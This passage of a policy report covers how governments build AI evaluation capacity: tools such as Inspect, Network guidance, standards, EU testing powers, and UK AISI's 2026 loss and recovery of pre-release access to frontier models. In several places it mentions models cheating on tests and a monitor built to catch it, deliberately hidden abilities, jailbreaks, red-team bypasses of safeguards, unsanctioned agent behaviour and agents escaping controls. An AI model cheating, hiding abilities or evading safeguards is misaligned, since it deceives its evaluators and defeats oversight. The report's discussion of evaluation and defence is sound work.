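When a tester's choices can change a score this much, two institutes cannot compare their results unless they make the same choices or at least report them. This is a strong argument for common protocols, but the protocols may not need to cover every detail, since some of the changes in the cybersecurity strand had no significant effect.

Institutes that share a tool also share its flaws, so they can agree on a wrong result. The automatic grader's weakness on the Japanese replies became visible only because people who knew Japanese had graded them too. In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes shared software and a baseline, but someone still had to work out that a file had the wrong name. Having the software did not provide this kind of skill. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also lists both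 skills and tools among the things evaluators need, but this is an experienced institute's opinion and not a measurement of what newcomers lack.

The joint exercises cannot show whether newcomers would do badly, because most of the people who ran the models came from established institutes and there was no group of beginners to compare them with. An inexperienced team with the same software and the corrected instructions might have done just as well. The exercises also reveal little about testing an unreleased model under a developer's conditions, because they used at most seven main test models, at least six of them open-weight.

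Kenya's participation is the closest thing to evidence about how a new institute fares. In the language exercise, its institute graded and analysed the Swahili replies. In the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the lead institutes, only one other institute contributed new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They conclude that taking part does not by itself give an institute control over testing, and they recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. They concede that they cannot tell from the records whether Kenya wanted to run the models or could have. Canada didn't run any either, so national income alone does not explain the pattern. Two exercises within a few months also gave a new institute very little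 time to change its role.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of whether skill spreads would take teams that have never evaluated a frontier model and assign them at random to three groups. The first would get only the software, the second would also get written guidance, and the third would get both and spend a month working alongside an experienced institute. A few experienced teams would run the same tests for comparison. National measurement institutes already run comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object separately.

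Every team would get the same open-weight models, computing budget and deadline, and would work without seeing the others' results. The organisers would need to know some of the right answers in advance. To test elicitation, they could train one model to hide an ability unless the tester asks in a particular way. They could also plant faults in the tasks, such as a misnamed file, a broken tool, a mistranslated word and a scoring rule that rewards cheating. They would then measure how close each team came to the known answers, how many of the faults it found, and whether its stated margin of error was realistic.

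The experiment would need more teams than the Network has members. Suppose teams with only the software find 30% of the planted faults on average and teams with hands-on training find 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need at least seven teams in each of the three groups, or 21 beginner teams in all. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many teams.

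Universities and small research groups could supply most of them. Adan and colleagues' study of twelve African evaluation projects includes some candidates. A team from two South African universities tested models on five southern African languages without outside funding, using university computers and paid cloud services. Sunbird AI in Uganda used only about 20 hours of high-end processor time for a study of speech recognition. Both teams controlled their own tests from start to finish, although neither tested for dangerous abilities.

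Six months later, every team would test a new model without help. If the second group did as well as the third, published guidance would be a cheap way to spread the skill. If only the third group did well, the money would be better spent sending staff to work at experienced institutes. All the models would be open-weight, so the study would not need any developer's agreement.

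## Shared software, guidance and standards in use

Such an experiment would give beginners software and written guidance that already exist. Britain and Singapore publish free test software, the Network has written a guide, and standards bodies and the EU have set out requirements for companies. Most of this material helps people run tests that someone else has designed, and new evaluators will probably start by running such tests.

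### How Inspect works

An evaluation in UK AISI's *Inspect* consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to its documentation. The dataset is usually a table with prompts in one column and the right answers, or guidance on grading, in the other. The solver gets an answer from the model. It may just send the prompt and collect the reply, or it may chain several steps together or let the model use tools as an agent. The scorer compares the final output with the answer in the table by matching text or by asking a model to judge.

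The introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of where things are and what people believe about them. In one item, Jackson leaves the hall while some boots are in the bathtub, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The model has to say where the boots were at the beginning. The solver makes the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A model also marks the answers, instead of a text-matching program, because the replies are likely to be wordy. The program is under 20 lines long, and an evaluator can run it on another company's model by changing one name in a command.

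Even this small program involves a decision about elicitation, namely whether to include the self-criticism step. An institute that leaves the step out may get a different score from the same model on the same questions, and it can't tell from the software which version suits its purpose.

Newcomers also get sandboxes (isolated environments for running code that a model writes), rules for approving an agent's actions, and a way to have people do the same tasks for comparison. They have to supply the model themselves. They can pay to use a commercial model through its developer's interface, or they can use an open-weight model if they have a computer that can run it or a company that hosts it.

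UK AISI acknowledged in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) that Inspect isn't enough for testing at scale. Evaluators also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to record and pay for calls to developers' models, and computers to host open-weight ones. AISI says every serious team builds these from scratch and rarely documents them. Its Playbook describes how it built its own, and it invites other organisations to use the description to build "their own AISI". The Playbook links to code only where open code exists, so a newcomer would still have to build or buy the rest.

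### Who uses Inspect and who maintains it

A second government has both used Inspect and added to it. CAISI has said publicly that it runs its evaluations on Inspect, and NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that CAISI built with Inspect to catch models cheating on tests. Several models check each transcript against a list of known tricks and rate their confidence that it shows cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported a case when the average was at least 5.

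Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. UK AISI says other government institutions have adopted it too, but doesn't name them. Apollo and METR were already experienced evaluators, so their choice is good evidence of the software's quality but weak evidence that it has created new evaluators. UK AISI counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect in 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026, but these totals don't show which countries the contributors work in or how much each of them did.

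Inspect's open licence lets other countries keep and change their own copies. The package listing for UK AISI's *inspect-ai* (2026) shows a release on 26 September 2026 and still labels the software "beta".

The ready-made tests are in a companion collection, Inspect Evals, which grew from over 90 evaluations in September 2025 to more than 200 by June 2026. UK AISI started it with Canada's Vector Institute and the non-profit Arcadia Impact, which maintains it under contract to UK AISI. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia had asked for enough money to expand its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Instead, the team shrank to 1.2 because UK AISI's budget was tight and a new tax requirement reduced the contract's value. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to respond to most bug reports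 and code contributions on time.

It asked donors for $50,000, which would bring its budget for three months to £90,000. At that rate, maintaining the collection would cost £360,000 a year, less than 1% of the roughly £50 million a year that the British government initially committed to UK AISI. Donors gave the money, including $10,000 from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who wrote that a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions. Arcadia lists CAISI, METR and the American research organisation RAND among the users, but UK AISI is the only institution it names as paying for the work. The sums are very small, but this free-riding almost left a core public tool without enough people to fix it.

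Arcadia was asking for money, which gave it a reason to describe its problems as serious, but it also collected detailed feedback from six users at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Some did not trust the tests and checked each one themselves, duplicating work the collection was supposed to save. Some tests crashed, while others produced wrong scores without warning because a tool was badly configured or the test gave points to a model that had cheated. Changes in outside software could also break a test or alter its behaviour unnoticed. An experienced team may notice an odd score, but a beginner has little to compare it with.

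### Moonshot and AILuminate

Singapore's Moonshot does much the same job with less programming. Each "recipe" pairs a dataset with a scoring method, and recipes are grouped into "cookbooks" that a tester can run from a web page. Testers can also use Moonshot to try to provoke bad answers by hand. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's media and technology regulator set up, maintains Moonshot, so Moonshot also depends on one government's support.

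Singapore used Moonshot in the joint language exercise, and the Network's guidance recommends it alongside Inspect. There is much less evidence that other governments use Moonshot for their own evaluations.

The foundation also publishes AI Verify, a toolkit that combines automated tests with checks on how a company manages its AI. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) compare several toolkits for use by European regulators and find AI Verify the closest in purpose to their own. Their main complaint is that it has no documented way to combine its results with those of other tools. A regulator that already used Inspect would have to combine the two sets of results itself.

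AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, and gives each system one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons publishes practice prompts but keeps others secret so that developers can't train on them. Anyone can read a published grade, and a ministry without testers could use it when choosing a product, so AILuminate is closer to shared results than to shared tools. But the grade covers ordinary misuse of a chatbot and would not show whether an agent can break into a computer network.

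### The Network's guide and its American model

The example of an institute testing a model on science questions comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide released in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is the Network's first completed guidance of this kind, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

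Much of its advice is specific enough to follow. It tells evaluators to label every version of a test, keep complete logs, try a small run before paying for a large one, and check whether the company hosting a model has made changes that weaken it. One of the most useful rules is to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. The Network calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score.

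The rule makes the score from a small test less precise. An evaluator with 100 questions would have only 20 to 30 left for the final score. At a score of 50%, the margin of error would then be about 18 to 22 percentage points either way, compared with ten if all 100 questions were used. To get back to ten points, the evaluator would need 330 to 500 questions in total. The Network says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning. It leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which may be the most important questions for a new institute.

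The Network's guide draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US agency NIST published for comment on 30 January 2026. The guide takes its three design principles from the draft: make results comparable, make the test resemble real use, and control the cost. It also refers readers to the draft about ten times, usually for more detail. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had already said in February that the members' preliminary agreement reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

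The guide supports NIST's claim to credit, though NIST has an obvious interest in making it. The advice on elicitation also relies on UK AISI's methods, and some of the advice on testing for businesses comes from a Singaporean starter kit. The bibliography lists publications by public bodies in the United States, Britain, Singapore and the EU, and none by the other six members' institutes. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that Australia contributed, so the bibliography doesn't capture every member's influence. It does suggest that members who arrive with a finished draft get more of their own practice into the shared guidance.

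### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers automated tests that already exist. For some of the subjects it leaves out, it sends readers to other publications.

| Subject left out | Further reading in the guide |
|---|---|
| Building a test | None |
| Interpreting the results | None |
| Red-teaming | None |
| Agents | The NIST draft, a METR protocol and two research papers |
| Assessment by experts in a field | None |
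| Propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave | None |
| Human uplift studies | A RAND paper of "preliminary suggestions" |
| Open-world evaluations, which use long and untidy real tasks | One research paper |

Several of these gaps are closing. The NIST draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a NIST report on statistical methods for benchmarks. In August 2026 NIST issued a draft on how organisations can build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. UK AISI also points to short papers by individual members. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test, except for dangerous details and material that could leak into training data. France's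 institute advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision their test will inform, then start small.

Much of the written guidance now available to beginners covers procedure, such as how to divide up the questions and what to record. Less of it covers judgement, such as whether a test measures the danger that worries a government or whether a model's answer should alarm a biologist. These are the subjects that matter most for frontier models. An institute could follow the guide perfectly and still not know how to test whether an agent can attack a power company.

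The gaps don't prove that the missing knowledge can only pass from person to person. Some of it may be hard to write down, but the gaps also have other causes. The Network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably run them first, and a guide to red-teaming for weapons would be dangerous to publish.

### Formal standards and the EU's code

Companies and regulators have more reason to follow a formal standard than a guide, because contracts and laws can refer to standards. But Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI and argue that companies no longer know which ones to follow.

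ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is one of the best-known AI standards. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and carrying out internal audits. An outside body can certify that a company meets them. The certificate shows that the company has a process for dealing with risk, but not how a particular model performed on any test, so a country can't use it as a substitute for an evaluation.

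The EU's AI Act relies on standards much more directly. The law sets broad duties, for instance that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the European Commission had not yet approved the sector-specific standards needed to apply the law. Until approved standards exist, companies and the authorities that check them have to decide for themselves what "accurate" means for a given product.

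The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025. The Network notes that the code's appendix on evaluations requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must have no flaw that would explain the result, the result must carry over to real use, and someone else must be able to repeat it. These requirements are sensible, but they do not include a passing score.

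The code also goes further than the Act by asking developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators can therefore exempt a developer from outside testing, which gives the EU a reason to train more.

### Who writes the standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, which vote on its standards. The experts who draft the text mostly work for companies, universities and governments, which pay for their time. A country can therefore have a vote but nobody available to attend the meetings. The European committees work similarly, through the national bodies of European countries, and the local subsidiaries of American companies can take part.

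Large companies can afford specialists for standards work. Two of the ten outside advisers to Faveri and colleagues held standards jobs at Microsoft. The group advised on a report that Google's charitable arm paid for, so its membership is only weak evidence of who sits on standards committees.

Governments can gain influence over standards by drafting text early. NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, a text for standards bodies to start from, and intends it to fit with present and future ISO/IEC testing standards. Anyone could comment on the outline in 2025. When NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University submitted their findings on the reliability of agents (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). Open comment periods give small countries a way to contribute that costs much less than years of committee meetings, though NIST decides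 which comments to accept.

### Do EU rules become the world's baseline?

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether developers can satisfy the EU with extra documents or must change the model that everyone gets. Schwab and colleagues also report Christoph's reasoning, which starts from a comparison with data protection.

European data-protection law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that collected, processed and stored people's data, and then had no economic reason to run a second, weaker system for everyone else. With AI, the costly part is the trained model, which can stay the same in every market. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, but those requirements could shape practice only if the EU specified them early enough.

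If Iradukunda is right that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, the code already falls within this exception, though only for developers that sign it.

Christoph is probably right about paperwork and Iradukunda about anything that a developer trains into a model, so they disagree less than they seem to. It's less certain what happens with safeguards that are neither paperwork nor trained into the model. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens usually runs separately from the model, so a developer could switch it off for one country without retraining the model. The developer might still keep the filter on everywhere, but it would do so to protect its reputation, not because of the law.

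Evaluation results are even easier to keep in one market. A developer's test for the EU also applies to the identical model sold in Brazil, but the developer may send the report only to the EU AI Office. Brazil might then get a safer model without any evidence that it is safer.

Testers in several countries could check part of this themselves by buying access to the same model and running the same refusal test with Inspect in the same week. Matching refusal rates would support Iradukunda's claim, at least for the safeguards they tested. The developer would only have to sell them access.

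### Public test facilities

The EU has gone furthest in building public places to test AI. It pays for testing and experimentation facilities where companies can try out products in realistic conditions for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. The facilities are already operating, but they are meant to help European companies sell reliable products, not to find out whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

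The AI Act also requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox by August 2027. A sandbox is a supervised arrangement in which a company works with regulators on a product before selling it, and small companies can take part free of charge. Britain's financial regulator launched the first one in 2016, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that the idea has spread to more than 70 jurisdictions. They also say that regulators often lack the technical equipment for this kind of cooperation. Some sandboxes offer mostly legal advice and do no testing.

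Buscemi and colleagues have built free software to fill that gap. It lets a regulator choose tests from a catalogue, puts the results of different tools into one format and writes separate reports for lawyers, engineers and the public. One pilot tested an Italian start-up's chatbot, which helps companies assess privacy risks. The testers found that some attack prompts got past its safeguards, and the results went into the official report. But they ran the tests outside the system and imported the scores, using the software only to combine and report results. The part that runs tests and the complete tamper-evident record have yet to be tried in a real case.

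The catalogue had ten tests when Buscemi and colleagues described it. They acknowledge that the company under examination helps choose the tests and can leave out those it expects to fail, which better software won't prevent. The final report lists which tests took place, and a regulator can insist on a minimum set, but it needs staff who know which tests to require. This paper shares two authors with the one that says regulators lack equipment, so the two are not independent evidence of the need.

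In the United States, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that scores models on test data their developers never see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, it starts with models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and will add other subjects later. NIST keeps the questions secret, which stops them leaking into training data, and the scores are comparable across models. The programme's stated purpose is to help developers understand how their models perform. Other governments could use the scores if NIST published them, but they would have to trust questions they couldn't inspect.

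Less of the infrastructure for poorer countries is for testing AI systems. India's government rents out GPUs at subsidised prices to start-ups and researchers, who could use them to test open-weight models. According to NIST, the Network also planned to continue its discussions at events including the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which reviews existing research, and a regular dialogue on AI governance, which brings governments together. Neither runs evaluations, so a ministry that wants to test a model still has to find its own staff, computers and access.

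## A case from 2026: which governments may test a model before release

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not examine one of the world's most capable models, even though the country had its own testers, computers and software. The institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article published in The Indian Express in May. CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. That is far below the $82 million in Dias's brief, which makes it more likely that the larger figure was only a budget request.

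### Mythos and the June export order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public because it feared that attackers would use the model to find software flaws. About 40 partner organisations received it. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The New York Times called the institute's work a blueprint for other governments. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister saying on 16 June that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, before their release.

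By then the US government had shown that it could cut off foreign access. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. The selected companies and agencies were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

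The order came after an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Frontier models stay on American servers while foreigners use them over the internet, and it is legally unsettled whether that counts as an export.

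Ten days before that order, the White House had published an executive order with a more systematic procedure. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, developers would voluntarily show their most capable models to the US government before showing them to any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models qualified.

### September: one model withheld, then a wider request

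Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI missed testing before release.

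The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint quotes him as saying that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to a letter the institute published in September, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

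The evidence for a wider restriction comes from unnamed officials. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply. Since the two anonymous officials work for different governments, the office very probably did make the request.

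It is harder to say what the request stopped. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to be complying, but Anthropic never publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

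Of the two models launched in early September, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but could not test Mythos 5.1 at all. It had the same staff and tools in both cases, so the difference must have come from a decision by Anthropic or by the US government. This one case shows that a leading evaluator can lose access to a model without losing any skill, but not how often this happens or whether a weaker institute would have lost more.

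### October to December: testing resumes

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost any access. He said the institute was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't establish that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

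Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had already been inaccessible for more than three weeks when Politico published its report.

Britain seems to have recovered its position through diplomacy. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a gathering of developers hosted by King Charles, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Nobody suggested that the institute had improved its tests first. This supports the earlier suspicion that goodwill matters at least as much as competence, although developers and American officials may also have wanted the institute's findings.

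The clearest evidence of renewed access came on 1 December, when UK AISI published results for a new cyber range called Zero Energy. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release. The range imitates a well-defended company and has no planted attack route. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to stay difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time it was used.

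GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Press reports gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours. That must have been one of its faster runs, because its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The result has important limits because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

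The Prime Minister saw the findings before publication, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to tell organisations to reassess their risks. UK AISI had no such warning to give about Mythos 5.1 in September. The institute says it will also test other companies' models on the range, but the December results cover only OpenAI's.

### What other governments could test

The EU had less access than Britain for most of this period. After the European Commission had negotiated for several weeks, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reports that the two sides had not settled the terms, including how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. A Commission spokesman said the offer would help the EU form a clear picture of the risks. But ENISA does not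 enforce the AI Act, and the offer to let it use Mythos does not commit Anthropic to letting the EU AI Office evaluate the model.

Australia, Canada, Japan and the other members of the Network could not test Mythos Preview in April, since UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had it. None of them had Mythos 5.1 at its release either. They could test the models that developers sold, such as Fable 5, which any institute could pay for and test with its safeguards on once it became available worldwide on 1 July. Governments outside the United States were therefore short mainly of time to test before release and of versions without safeguards.

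### The American and British reasons

A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because the first government to test a model that finds unknown flaws in common software can fix some of them before others learn of them, and many of those flaws will be in American systems. UK AISI recruits partly from British intelligence agencies, so American officials could reasonably wonder where its findings might go. Sharing an unfiltered model also carries the risks of theft and misuse described earlier, and UK AISI had recently reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5.

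The official also said that the request applied "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if American agencies had already tested the model, which is possible. But the policy was hard for an ally to plan around, because "trusted partner" has no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The US government has published neither its testing framework nor its evaluations, according to a fellow quoted in the AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook*. Britain therefore couldn't find out how to qualify or how long it might wait.

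Britain mainly argued that "these risks do not stop at national borders", according to a government statement quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A model restricted to American organisations can still attack a British hospital if somebody steals it or an agent escapes its controls. American users also benefit from a second tester. In the spring, the institute's red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and told the company, which could then strengthen them.

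Britain also had its own interests to protect. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting the country as an "honest broker" between nations on AI, a role that depends heavily on an institute with early access to models. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The two governments' aims are compatible if the American review has a time limit. Suppose a developer finishes a model 14 days before release. If the American review takes the first ten days, UK AISI gets four, which is even less than the short time it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To give both governments enough time for useful testing, the developer would have to delay the release or the two institutes would have to test at the same time.

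### Access by consent and access by law

UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change that. A developer can withhold its next model without cancelling its agreement. The US government isn't a party to these agreements, but it can suspend them in practice. It used a binding order in June, and in September a request was apparently enough.

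Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

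| | UK AISI's voluntary agreements | The EU's power under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The developer's consent | Law |
| Usual timing | Before release | When the Commission has grounds to investigate |
| Models covered | Whatever the developer offers | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | A possible fine |
| If the test finds a danger | The institute tells the developer and the government | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |

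The EU's power is stronger but would not have solved Britain's problem in September. It lets the Commission investigate models but doesn't guarantee a routine test before every release. It also applies only to models that developers place on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the model probably fell outside the Act. A developer that dislikes the Commission's demands can keep its best model out of Europe, though it would lose sales there.

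An American export order would create a harder conflict. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 in mid-June, Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine and breaking an American order. Companies may lawfully decline a request, however. If Britain had a law like the EU's, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that the law required them to cooperate with UK AISI on any model they sold in Britain. They might still have agreed to the White House's request to avoid a quarrel with their own government.

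The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to have such a law. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British safeguards. The committee proposes a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could pause risky training and stop deployments. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Separating the two bodies would avoid the double role that CFG criticised in the EU AI Office, and the bill would give Britain legal power to go with its experienced testers.

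Where access depends on a company's consent, the company can withhold results as well as models, even from a parliament. In October the evaluator METR reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the published version had passages blacked out. The committee's chair asked for the full report. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) records that Anthropic refused because the missing passages could help its competitors, and that the chair asked again on 4 December, this time for a confidential copy.

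### Pooling among middle-sized powers

Countries without a frontier developer could try to reduce their dependence by working together. UK AISI has an agreement with Australia to share research findings, and another with its Canadian counterpart. Partners can split the work of building tests, lend each other staff and read each other's results. This would give them better tools, more skill and perhaps more computing power.

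It does much less for access. UK AISI's partners didn't have Mythos Preview, but they could at least learn from the institute's findings because it had the model. They had nobody to learn from about Mythos 5.1, which the institute lacked too.

Suppose each of three institutes has an 80% chance of getting a new model before release. If the chances are independent, at least one institute gets the model 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the time. But if a single decision in Washington admits or excludes all foreign governments, the chance stays at 80%, however many institutes join. The September request named only Britain's institute, so it may not have been a decision about foreigners in general. Anthropic's limit on Mythos 5.1 did apply to foreigners in general, since it shut out everyone outside the United States.

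Membership of a close alliance did not guarantee early testing either. Britain, Australia and Canada all belong to the Five Eyes with the United States. Australia and Canada had good reason to want early tests because, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI's models had breached their government systems.

Pooling could help more if the partners bargained together. They might agree, for example, that none of their ministries will buy a developer's products unless one of their institutes can test its new models first. A large group of buyers would have some influence over a company that wants government contracts, but less over the White House. Each government would also be tempted to break the agreement to get early access to a useful product. Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and hopes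 for a global agreement, but that would need the support of the American administration, which rejected the idea in September.

### Practising on open-weight models

Once an institute has downloaded an open-weight model, no government can withdraw it, and the institute can examine it more freely than it can most closed models. Open-weight models are therefore good for learning to run a test harness, elicit a model's abilities and read transcripts.

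Open models are also getting closer to the frontier. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In a September report, Mozilla, which promotes open software, put the overall gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

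The faster models improve, the more a lag of a few months matters. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long (2^(−7/4) ≈ 0.30). An institute could correct for a steady trend like this, at least roughly.

Sudden jumps are more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy range in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest model in late June, and GPT-6 Astra launched in September. An open model four to seven months behind the frontier in September would have matched closed models from about February to May, which predate GPT-5.6 Sol. It would probably have failed too, and an institute that tested only that model could have concluded that well-defended networks were still safe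 from AI.

An institute also can't use open models to check whether a particular company's safeguards work. Without early access, it can test those safeguards only after the product is released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access in any case, by helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify claims about AI. This work would keep its staff useful during another interruption in access, but it wouldn't let them find out what an unreleased model can do.

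An institute that relies on open-weight models still depends on their developers to keep publishing new ones, and many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies. The institute can use the copies it has indefinitely, but they fall further behind the frontier every month.

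## Cases from the private evaluation market

Private organisations also test frontier models but, as with UK AISI, the developer usually decides whether to give them access. That will partly change from 2028, when Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

### Who the private evaluators are and who pays them

METR and Apollo Research work alongside contractors such as Irregular, which runs security tests with developers. The table lists private evaluators' best-known work on frontier models.

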